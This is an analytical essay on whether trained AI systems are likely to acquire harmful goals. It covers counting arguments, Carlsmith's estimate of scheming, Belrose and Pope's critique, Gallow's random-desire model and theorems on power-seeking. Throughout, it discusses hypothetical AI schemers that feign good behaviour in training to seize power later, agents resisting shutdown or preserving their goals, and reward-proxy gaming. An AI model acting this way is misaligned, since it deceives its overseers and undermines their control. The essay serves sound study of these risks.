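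## Are harmful goals likely because there are more of them?

Gyges traces the counting argument about harmful goals to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot on this map because they share the same kind of brain. The region around the dot contains minds that are more intelligent but still recognisably people, and a wider region contains whatever those minds might turn into. "Artificial intelligence" could refer to almost any point outside the dot, so Yudkowsky thought that asking what AIs will do was a trick question.

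Yudkowsky wrote that there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds whose design fits into a trillion binary digits. The claim that some mind has a given property therefore has that many chances to be true, while the claim that every mind has it has that many chances to be false. He concluded that people should avoid saying what all minds do, or what no mind does. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* likewise argues that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

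A large space of possible designs supports the claim that some design has a particular goal, because a single example makes the claim true. Two to the power of a trillion designs is about 10 to the power of 301 billion. If only one in 10³⁰ wanted paperclips, the number that did would still have about 301 billion digits, only 30 fewer than the total. The same reasoning implies that some possible mind is devoted to human welfare. But someone who picked designs at random would find one that wanted paperclips only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Companies don't pick designs at random, so the probability that a company builds one could be higher or lower than that.

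By 2013 Yudkowsky was also writing about likelihood. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) would do nothing we find worthwhile with the galaxy. It would be unlikely to hit on the right preferences by accident. That is probably true, but Gyges objects that nobody makes AI this way. The nearest equivalent is an untrained neural network, whose internal numbers are still random, and it produces nothing or noise. Developers train a network before they use it, so a useful count would include only the networks that do well in training.

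### Counting the models that do well in training

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a counting argument of that kind about schemers. He uses the term for AIs that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. They train it by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's numbers that tend to improve its score. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could score highly. One wants gold coins. Another wants something that is correlated with gold coins in training, such as round gold objects. A third wants the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, which may want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else in the long run, and collects coins because a high score helps it gain power. The first three need fairly specific goals and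 the schemer doesn't, so there are more possible schemers with high scores. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It is better than counting all possible minds because it accounts for how training selects among them. But it assumes that scheming would work, which he considers uncertain. For instance, if training kept changing a model's goals however well the model performed, pretending would not protect those goals.

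He doesn't rely on the strict argument, because it treats all high-scoring models as equally likely, and gradient descent may favour one whole kind over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. In a later version of the example, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 1,000/1,101, or about 91 per cent, if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33 per cent if every cuisine is. If Bob loves Mexican food and dislikes Chinese, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

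Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals, a bias in training too slight to notice in one step could outweigh the difference over many steps. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal that scores well, and that each step of gradient descent can cut the set of goals at least in half. A hundred steps would then be enough to pick out the non-schemer goals, and training a very large model may take more than a million. He made up the ratio, and the steps would help only if something about training favoured non-schemer goals.

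Carlsmith does find one version persuasive to some degree, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score highly in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training won't produce one. He admits that this is "not especially principled". The argument still depends partly on the number of goals that lead to scheming. A model might also do well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but he gives that possibility less weight because very few goals lead to it. He also worries that scheming may seem plausible to him because people around him take it so seriously.

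Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. His estimate is for a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and is trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. One of his reasons for hope is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, because it must work out that it should do well in training and keep checking whether it could escape. In a rough calculation, he supposes that deciding to do well takes 10 of the 10,000 steps of computation available, or 0.1 per cent. A schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest model, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the network's parameters. If saving computation and saving parameters matter about equally in training, then training should favour the honest model. This argument is about what training selects, so it would hold however many schemer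 goals there were.

### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits when it gives the right answers on its training data but fails on new data. A network that succeeds on new data must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training data. The parody's conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits, because there are more of them. Before deep learning, many researchers did expect this of any model with more adjustable numbers than data points.

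Belrose and Pope work through an example in which a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000², or 100 million, possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair, or roughly 10 to the power of 430,100,828. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 assignments get all of those right. The share of these that also get more than half of the new problems right was too small for the standard software Belrose and Pope used, but it can be calculated with logarithms and is about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. If every assignment that fitted the training problems were equally likely, the network would have had almost no chance of learning addition. Yet networks trained on this task do work on new problems.

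The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse on new data, since they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better and never do worse, at least when engineers adjust the training settings to suit the width.

Networks do well on new data even though they can represent functions that do badly on it. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on a set of extra examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent. The poisoned networks also lay close to the good ones, meaning that their internal numbers were similar. So ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they exist all around the good one.

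Gyges adds an example from language. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that no method could feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. As Gyges reads them, their main argument is that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. But nearly all of those are nonsense that no well-designed program would consider, and programs trained on data now routinely hold such conversations.

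### Does an AI have a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which they reject because of paradoxes like Bertrand's. They say dice give each face the same chance only because people make them that way. Huemer restricts the principle to whatever explains everything else, but they argue that even this version wouldn't help, because an AI's goals don't explain its behaviour in the required way.

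Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that an AI has something like a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If this were true, the goal would explain the AI's behaviour, and under Huemer's rule we might be able to treat the possible goals as equally probable. Belrose and Pope think that a trained network is instead a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people use for patterns in its behaviour. A separate slot would be wasteful, because the engine would have to be able to pursue goals the system never had. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

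Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system needn't govern what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning program uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. Even with a very large number of plans to choose from, they expect the program to pick plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the room over and over and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. That isn't scheming, but the patient still doesn't get the operation, so the example is less reassuring about unintended behaviour in general.

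Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there and knows the flight will take her. If an AI plans this way, its goal explains its behaviour just as well, whether or not its network contains a separate slot for it. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a looser sense. But his reply does not justify the strict count, because an AI can have a real goal without every goal being equally likely.

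Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Showing that the number of possible schemers isn't evidence for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure, because it only removes one reason to expect scheming. They also offer some direct evidence that scheming is unlikely. For example, it needs chains of if-then reasoning, which they expect to be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. But this difficulty matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can continue a chain from one line to the next.

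### Was it a mistake to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith accepts that the hazy argument would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability. He thinks this would have been reasonable before the evidence came in, even for someone who knew about the paradoxes of indifference. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he spent the afternoon playing golf. A guess that he went to the cinema would have been incorrect, but it is unclear why that should change our guess about his dinner.

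He also asks what Belrose and Pope would use in place of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and nothing points to anyone in particular, most of us would give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. We would do this even though nobody designed the town to make those chances equal, as manufacturers do with dice. Anyone who rejects counting has to explain why it seems right here but not for AI goals. One difference is that the residents are already separate individuals, whereas the range of possible goals has no natural divisions.

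Neural networks' success on new data would be evidence against scheming if the feature that makes training avoid overfitting also made it avoid schemers. Carlsmith says critics haven't identified such a feature. The feature can't simply be consistency between training and later use, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. If it is a preference for simple functions, it might favour schemers, which can have simpler goals. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on new problems. A schemer would try to pass such tests, so good results are much stronger evidence against overfitting than against scheming.

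Another objection is that researchers had already solved overfitting. Early researchers presumably had many failures when training neural networks, and the methods in use today are the ones that survived. Nobody has a comparable history of preventing scheming, and if Yudkowsky is right, people may get only one chance with a superintelligence. The objection is fair about which networks we see, since even the finding that wider networks do no worse depends on adjusting the training settings. But it doesn't explain why the methods work when bad solutions vastly outnumber good ones. If a few adjustments are enough to find good solutions anyway, the ratio of bad solutions to good ones was a poor guide to how hard the problem was.

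### What should be counted?

In the online discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger argued that counting functions, as the parody does, is a mistake because many different settings of a network can compute the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a machine has 8 million binary digits of memory. If it memorises its training data in a table that takes up half of them, the other 4 million can hold anything, so 2 to the power of 4,000,000 settings contain the table. If it instead uses a rule that takes up only 1,000 digits, 7,999,000 are free, so 2 to the power of 7,999,000 settings contain the rule, which is vastly more. In general, a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of all settings contain a given program of *L* digits, and this fraction is also the program's weight in Solomonoff's method. Counting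 settings therefore gives the right answer about overfitting, at least for this machine. Belrose objected that such calculations describe an idealised kind of learning that works quite differently from gradient descent, and that nobody had done the count for real networks.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, applied the corrected count to goals. He argued that far more programs have a goal such as "aardvark" or "abacus" than have the goal "helpfulness". Equivalently, a program that specifies helpfulness takes more digits to write than one that leaves the goal to whatever happens to be in memory. All these goals fit the training data, because a capable agent with any of them would scheme and give the right answers. Byrnes concedes that if the AI can't scheme, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

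A commenter replied that once we weight goals by simplicity, counting them no longer seems to add anything to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Others correctly answered that we can multiply the number of goals by their weights, but the conclusion then depends as much on the weights as on the number.

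In a calculation in Carlsmith's report, a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, so 50 binary digits are enough to pick out any one of them, including helpfulness. If each digit takes up one of the network's parameters, that is 50 out of a trillion, which he regards as a tiny share. But if every extra digit halves a goal's probability, as in Solomonoff's method, 50 digits make it 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less likely. The result therefore depends heavily on how training responds to the extra digits.

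Alex Turner, an AI researcher who commented on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, reached a similar view. He objects mainly to counting functions and doesn't reject the principle of indifference altogether. To repair the argument, he says, someone would have to estimate how much of the space of network settings leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that do the same thing. This is very hard, and anyone who could do it would probably also contribute to the general theory of why networks succeed on new data. Until someone does, he thinks the counting argument provides almost no evidence that standard training will produce schemers.

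Turner limits his conclusion. He says he isn't arguing that it is easy to give AI the right goals, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. He also worries about people giving AI agents large tasks and about governments misusing AI. Since developers now train many models to carry out long tasks as agents, his criticism does not cover some of the most important cases. It still applies when someone merely counts those agents' possible goals to conclude that they will scheme.

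### Many reasons to paint a barn red

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for expecting harmful goals in their 2025 book. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI may not want what its developers trained it to pursue, because there are many ways to do well in training. An AI that learns to paint a barn red needn't care about red barns. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. These preferences would all lead it to paint the barn red during training, but could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is more intelligent or has more control over its surroundings.

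Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, but when sperm banks made it possible to have hundreds of children, few men rushed to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about a deal in which, for $1, a million children would each be born with one of your chromosomes. That is the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children, yet 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. They warn against taking the poll seriously, since their followers aren't typical and some people may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" offering the deal. Evolution is also only one example of a selection process, and it acts on genes, whereas AI training directly changes the network that produces the behaviour.

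*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that an AI which developers grow rather than design will probably pursue something that seems pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect. The book also makes a stronger claim, which Gyges quotes, that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges argues that this makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two sets, because otherwise nobody could be so sure that researchers will fail. He finds the same reasoning in the book's claim that an AI would not keep people as they are, because we would not be its favourite among all the things it could create.

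Gyges is right about that sentence. If the result is the same "no matter how" the AI was trained, facts about training can't be the reason for it, and the size of the space is the obvious alternative explanation. But he goes too far when he treats the whole case as an argument from the number of possible goals. The story of the barn is about what rewards fail to distinguish, and the comparison with evolution is about what one selection process produced. Both could be good evidence even if nobody had estimated how many kinds of mind are possible. Gyges also says that training data come mostly from people, and that developers start from systems they already have and can study. Those facts make some goals more likely than others, but they don't guarantee that the likely ones are good.

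The number of ways to go wrong also depends on whether an AI's good traits come together. Suppose an AI needs 20 traits to be safe and has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring each. Its chance of acquiring all of them is about 12 per cent if they are independent, but 90 per cent if they always come together. Researchers have found that language models trained to write flawed computer code also started to behave badly in unrelated ways, which suggests that traits are connected and that training an AI in one good trait might produce others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as minor good news and apply it to fairly weak AIs. They therefore let evidence about training affect their view, which is hard to reconcile with "no matter how".

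### Are friendly goals rare however one counts?

The critic who used the example of animals' legs in 2026 compared counting arguments to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map. Similarly, the critic said, the share of minds that are dangerous may look larger or smaller depending on how we reduce complicated minds to a list of goals.

One participant replied that this hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space on almost any measure, unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. The critic called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", since it counts measures instead of goals. The participant then proposed considering every possible setting of a gigantic language model's internal numbers. Some of those settings would make the model superintelligent, and presumably only a minute fraction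 of these would make it friendly. The critic accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but answered that a selection process can make a rare trait common.

The participant who thought friendly goals were rare also illustrated his view with made-up figures. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. Training on human text would raise this to perhaps 20 per cent, and further training to about 50 per cent. So even on his view, training could make friendliness as likely as not, and he agreed that nearly all the work lies in estimating its effect. When developers train a model, they try to supply the specific information that a measure would need to favour friendly goals.

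### The premise that counting needs

Training succeeded in the addition example even though the 992 problems fit an astronomical number of functions. The best version of the argument for harmful goals starts from a similar point, that the training data don't determine which goal an AI will have. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and many goals would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later, when the AI has more power or fewer people are watching. A schemer is the extreme case, because almost any long-term goal could lead it to behave well for now.

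It follows that a harmful goal is compatible with the data. To conclude that one is likely, we need a further premise about inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to select some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If we call the average probability that training produces a particular goal of some kind that kind's weight, the odds of a harmful goal are

(number of harmful goals × their weight) / (number of safe goals × their weight).

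Suppose 1,000 harmful goals fit the training data for every safe one. The table shows how the result changes if training favours individual safe goals.

| Weight of a safe goal relative to a harmful one | Probability of a harmful goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Only the first row follows from counting alone, and it assumes training treats every goal alike, which is very different from how training treats functions in the addition example. The missing premise is that training doesn't favour safe goals strongly enough to make up for their smaller number. This premise could be true, and the sperm banks are some evidence for it, but the human writing in training data, which *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* emphasises, may count against it.

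The argument is also only sound if most unintended goals are harmful. A robot that paints barns because it likes smooth arm movements is harmless as long as it is content to keep painting. It becomes a threat if it wants as much smooth movement as possible and is powerful enough to use the world's resources to get it. Ngo and Kokotajlo disagreed about how common such unlimited wants are, and counting the possible motives for painting a barn doesn't settle that either.

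## What probability distributions over goals have been proposed?

People who call some kind of goal likely seldom specify a probability distribution over possible goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow did so in *Instrumental Divergence* to test Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology, because these are useful for almost any goal. If the thesis is right, we might be able to predict that a superintelligence will be dangerous without knowing what it wants.

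### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He represents her desires by a function that gives a number to every world, meaning every complete way things could turn out. The better a world satisfies her desires, the higher its number, so if she wants only paperclips, a world with more paperclips gets a higher number.

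Gallow counts Sia's desires as randomly sampled if our probabilities for the numbers measuring how much she likes each world meet three conditions. First, the expected number is the same for every world. Second, each world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected number as below it. Third, learning how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for how much she likes the others. Drawing each world's number independently from the same bell curve would meet all three conditions.

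Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the worlds' numbers, weighted by how probable each world would be if she performed the act. Gallow's Proposition 3 is that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. Any desires that favour the first act can be reversed, so that a world 3 points above the expected number is now 3 points below it. The reversed desires are just as probable, and they favour the second act by the same margin. So if Sia must either go on calculating digits of pi or stop to use humanity's atoms for something else, she is equally likely to prefer either.

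With three or more acts, some can be more probable than others, but only within limits. By Proposition 5, each of *n* acts has a probability of at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

of being the one Sia chooses, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act beats its first rival half the time. If it does, it probably has a high expected utility, so its probability of beating the next rival is at least one half as well. No act can have a probability above 50 per cent, because it has to beat every rival and beats any one of them only half the time. The proposition assumes that the description of a world includes what Sia did, so that she may care about the act itself.

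If killing everyone and devoting herself to human welfare are two of three acts open to Sia, this minimum gives each a probability of at least 25 per cent. Listing more of the alternatives separately lowers both minimums, although nothing about Sia has changed.

Proposition 4 is that, if the numbers come from a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by the magnitude of the probabilities that an act *A* gives to the worlds *W*:

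‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(*W*)²).

If an act is certain to lead to one world, its magnitude is √(1²) = 1. If it leads to one of four worlds with equal probability, its magnitude is √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2.

The expected utility of the second act is the average of four independent numbers. High and low numbers tend to cancel, so the average is typically only half as far from the middle as a single number. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If Sia chooses between one certain act and two that are each spread evenly over four worlds, she picks the certain one about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. In one of Gallow's examples, the three probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

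Gallow doubts that this preference for certainty would lead Sia to seek technology or resources. The results of new technology are hard to foresee, so inventing it may leave more to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them could depend on how they fought back.

### Single plans and kinds of plan

Gallow finds that in decisions with several stages, Sia tends to favour choices that allow more choices later. For example, if someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one, she has ten possible plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, and nine of the ten begin with waiting, so the probability that she waits on the first day is 90 per cent.

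Favoring choices that leave more options open isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose that Sia, an AI, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, and so on. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random, she will probably play.

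She is also likely to keep her present desires in some decisions. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change her desires in a way that would make her choose *a*. She could keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If each of these three results is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is compatible with that, since it concerns only what random desires would usually favour.

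Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will rarely say either.

A reader of an online draft objected that more control over the future would help satisfy the vast majority of random desires, so most agents would improve their technology early and use it later. Gallow replied that Sia may favour improving technology because more plans begin that way, but may also disfavour it because those plans may leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

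The reader answered that Gallow had compared single plans when he should have compared kinds of plan. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another improves technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. By Proposition 3, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But to predict whether she will improve her technology, we have to compare all the plans that begin with improving it with all those that don't. Her favorite plan could nearly always be one that begins this way, even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, just as nine of the ten plans for the prizes begin with waiting. The reader added that technology would still be an advantage if the example were designed so that neither of Gallow's two tendencies applied.

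Whether the reader's objection is convincing depends on the third condition, independence. Suppose Sia can move a dial to +1 or −1 with her present tools, or to +10 or −10 with better ones. If her desires for the four positions are independent, each position is her favourite a quarter of the time, so she improves her tools half the time. If instead she always wants the dial as high as possible or as low as possible, she improves her tools every time. The objection is convincing in this second case, where Sia values similar worlds similarly.

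Most familiar goals are of that kind. A paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips almost as much as one with a million and one. If Sia's desires were independent, she might love one world and hate another that differs from it by a single grain of sand. Training could hardly produce such desires, because it relies on the system applying what it learns from some cases to similar ones. Gallow doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks it is fair to worry that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it, and he assumes random sampling only to see what would follow.

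### Theorems about power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption of independence. It requires only that swapping outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that every range of desires has some probability, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something. An agent whose goals are drawn this way is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. This supports the idea that agents tend to seek power, but most real choices close some options to open others.

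The paper proves that many of those choices can't be ranked without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally probable. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should choose the first position, where it is certain to succeed, over the second, where its chance is 5/6. But an agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the second, because that outcome then has a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3, so neither position gives more power for every goal.

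The uncertainty shrinks if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything would help achieve almost any goal. The paper doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and it leaves open whether their values might make them averse to seeking power.

In 2021 Turner, who later criticised counting arguments about scheming, published a theorem with several colleagues about what is best for an agent under most goals. They defined "most" by counting the ways to assign a fixed set of rewards to states. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and the states carry rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The general theorem shows that keeping more options open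 is best for most goals, in this sense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't show that agents are likely to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Showing that power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent would do anything to get it. For example, Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

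He also thinks resistance to shutdown enters the argument at a later stage. It would explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why the AI was trying to do so. Turner and his colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but this isn't part of their theorem.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 97 of the 100 states, the highest reward falls there in 97 per cent of the shuffles. By the theorem's standard, most agents would then choose to count sheep for ever, and the danger would be easy to remove. It seems more likely that an agent would see little difference between 97 ways of counting sheep and being shut down. If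 so, the number of states can't be used to predict how an agent would regard shutdown in the original case either.

His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values shows little about which values it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, many more of the shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

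This is a strong objection to using shuffles as probabilities. Thorstad is less convincing when he adds that a superintelligence with even imperfect moral learning would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As Dung argues, an agent may understand morality without caring about it. The machine may well reach Thorstad's conclusion, but its goals would depend on its training, which neither he nor the theorem models.

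### Shorter descriptions of goals

A measure can also favour some goals from the start. In his paper on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. His examples of simple goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi and making paperclips. He is comparing how hard these AIs would be to build, and he doesn't assign probabilities to their goals. Since nobody would pay for a machine that counts sand, designers also wouldn't choose that goal just because it is easy to install.

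We could get probabilities from the remark by using Solomonoff's method, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in its description. Suppose the goal of calculating pi takes 100 binary digits to describe and human values take 1,000. Calculating pi would then start out 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹, times as probable as human values. With a ratio that large, evidence about training could almost never make human values likely.

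But the lengths depend on how we encode goals. A short program can print the digits of pi in any common programming language. A program that recognises paperclips from raw camera images would be much longer, and one that picks out the grains of sand on Boracay would also have to identify the island. So even the goals Bostrom calls simple differ in complexity. In Carlsmith's calculation, by contrast, a fixed number of digits specifies any concept the model already has. If the model has the concepts "pi", "paperclip" and "kindness", the three goals have the same weight.

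The relevant encoding is the one a particular system uses, which depends partly on its training. Bostrom's remark is plausible if programmers have to write out an AI's goals from scratch, but less so if the system has learned human concepts from text. His paper also describes ways to predict an AI's goals that don't depend on simplicity. If the designers are competent, we can predict its goals from what they want it to do, and if engineers copy a human brain in software, the copy might inherit that person's motives.

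### The settings of a neural network

Hubinger's objection to counting functions suggests a third measure, the share of a neural network's possible settings that produce each kind of behaviour. For example, a network might have one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and two internal numbers, *w* and *b*. It outputs 1 if *wx* + *b* is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It always outputs 1 if *w* = 2 and *b* = 1, or if *w* = 5 and *b* = 3. There are infinitely many such settings, but the network can compute only four functions.

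If we draw *w* and *b* separately from the same bell curve, the four functions aren't equally probable. On a graph of *w* against *b*, the settings that always give 1 fill a wedge of 135 degrees out of 360 (37.5 per cent), while those that copy the input fill only 45 degrees (12.5 per cent). The last column of the table shows what happens if the bell curve for *w* is eight times as wide as the one for *b*.

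| What the network does | Equal weight for each function | Same bell curve for *w* and *b* | Bell curve for *w* eight times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 25% | 37.5% | 27% |
| Always outputs 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 27% |
| Copies the input | 25% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Reverses the input | 25% | 12.5% | 23% |

The two functions that ignore the input are the simplest, and most settings produce one of them. Their share depends on the distribution we draw the numbers from, so counting settings still requires choosing a distribution. But engineers make that choice whenever they start to train a network, because they have to draw its initial numbers from some distribution.

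*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect in larger networks, with ten layers of 40 units each. Each network had seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1, so there were 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million random settings and recorded which function each one computed. To estimate a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in a fixed order and measured how far the list could be compressed. A list of all zeros compresses far more than a list with no pattern.

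When they drew the internal numbers from a fairly narrow bell curve, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra binary digit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra digit, so a random setting of those numbers was about as likely to give a function of one level of complexity as of another. If they had picked the functions themselves at random, they would almost always have got a complicated one.

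With a bell curve eight times as wide, the preference for simple functions was weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complicated functions that the network usually computed one of those. The number of complicated functions can therefore outweigh even an enormous bias toward simple ones, depending on the exact strength of the bias, which the researchers had to measure.

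They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and picking one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64. The networks with the stronger bias did clearly better than the others when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complicated.

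Of the three measures, this one comes closest to a real training process. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites a comparison between drawing random network settings until some fit the training data and finding settings that fit by gradient descent. Across many data sets and network designs, the two methods found the same functions with roughly the same probabilities. The number of settings that compute a function is therefore a fair guide to how often training finds it, at least in tasks where researchers can check. But nobody can list the functions that a large language model might compute, and developers train such models in several stages with different data and rewards.

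### Why a simple function need not be a good goal

The simplest function that fits the training data may not be the one the developers wanted. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the function that the more strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. Such a solution can pass tests on new data of the same kind but fail when people use the system elsewhere. For example, if developers reward a cleaning robot whenever a camera detects no dirt, "keep dirt away from the camera" may be a simpler rule than "keep the room clean".

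A function also differs from a goal, because it specifies the output for each input but not what the system is trying to achieve. A simple goal can lead to complicated behaviour, as the goal of winning does in chess. An honest model and a schemer may give the same outputs in every situation that developers test. On those inputs they compute the same function, so we can't use its simplicity to tell which model training has produced. Their outputs differ only in situations that training didn't cover, such as a real opportunity to take power.

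Even a strong preference for simple functions allows for rare exceptions. For example, one function outputs 0 for all 128 combinations of inputs, while 128 other functions output 1 for exactly one combination. Specifying which combination is the exception takes seven binary digits. If each digit halves a function's probability, and we ignore the few digits needed to say that there is an exception, each function with an exception is 2⁷ = 128 times less probable than the one without. Together, the 128 functions are therefore just as probable as the one without exceptions. Training on 64 combinations would rule out only the half whose exceptions are among those 64.

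## Which values does training produce?

A measure over possible goals can at best stand in for the processes that give a real system its values. In the online discussion of an essay called *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, one commenter suggested asking how probable a set of values is, given the conditions in which an agent develops. For a trained AI, we could write this as

P(*V* | *T*),

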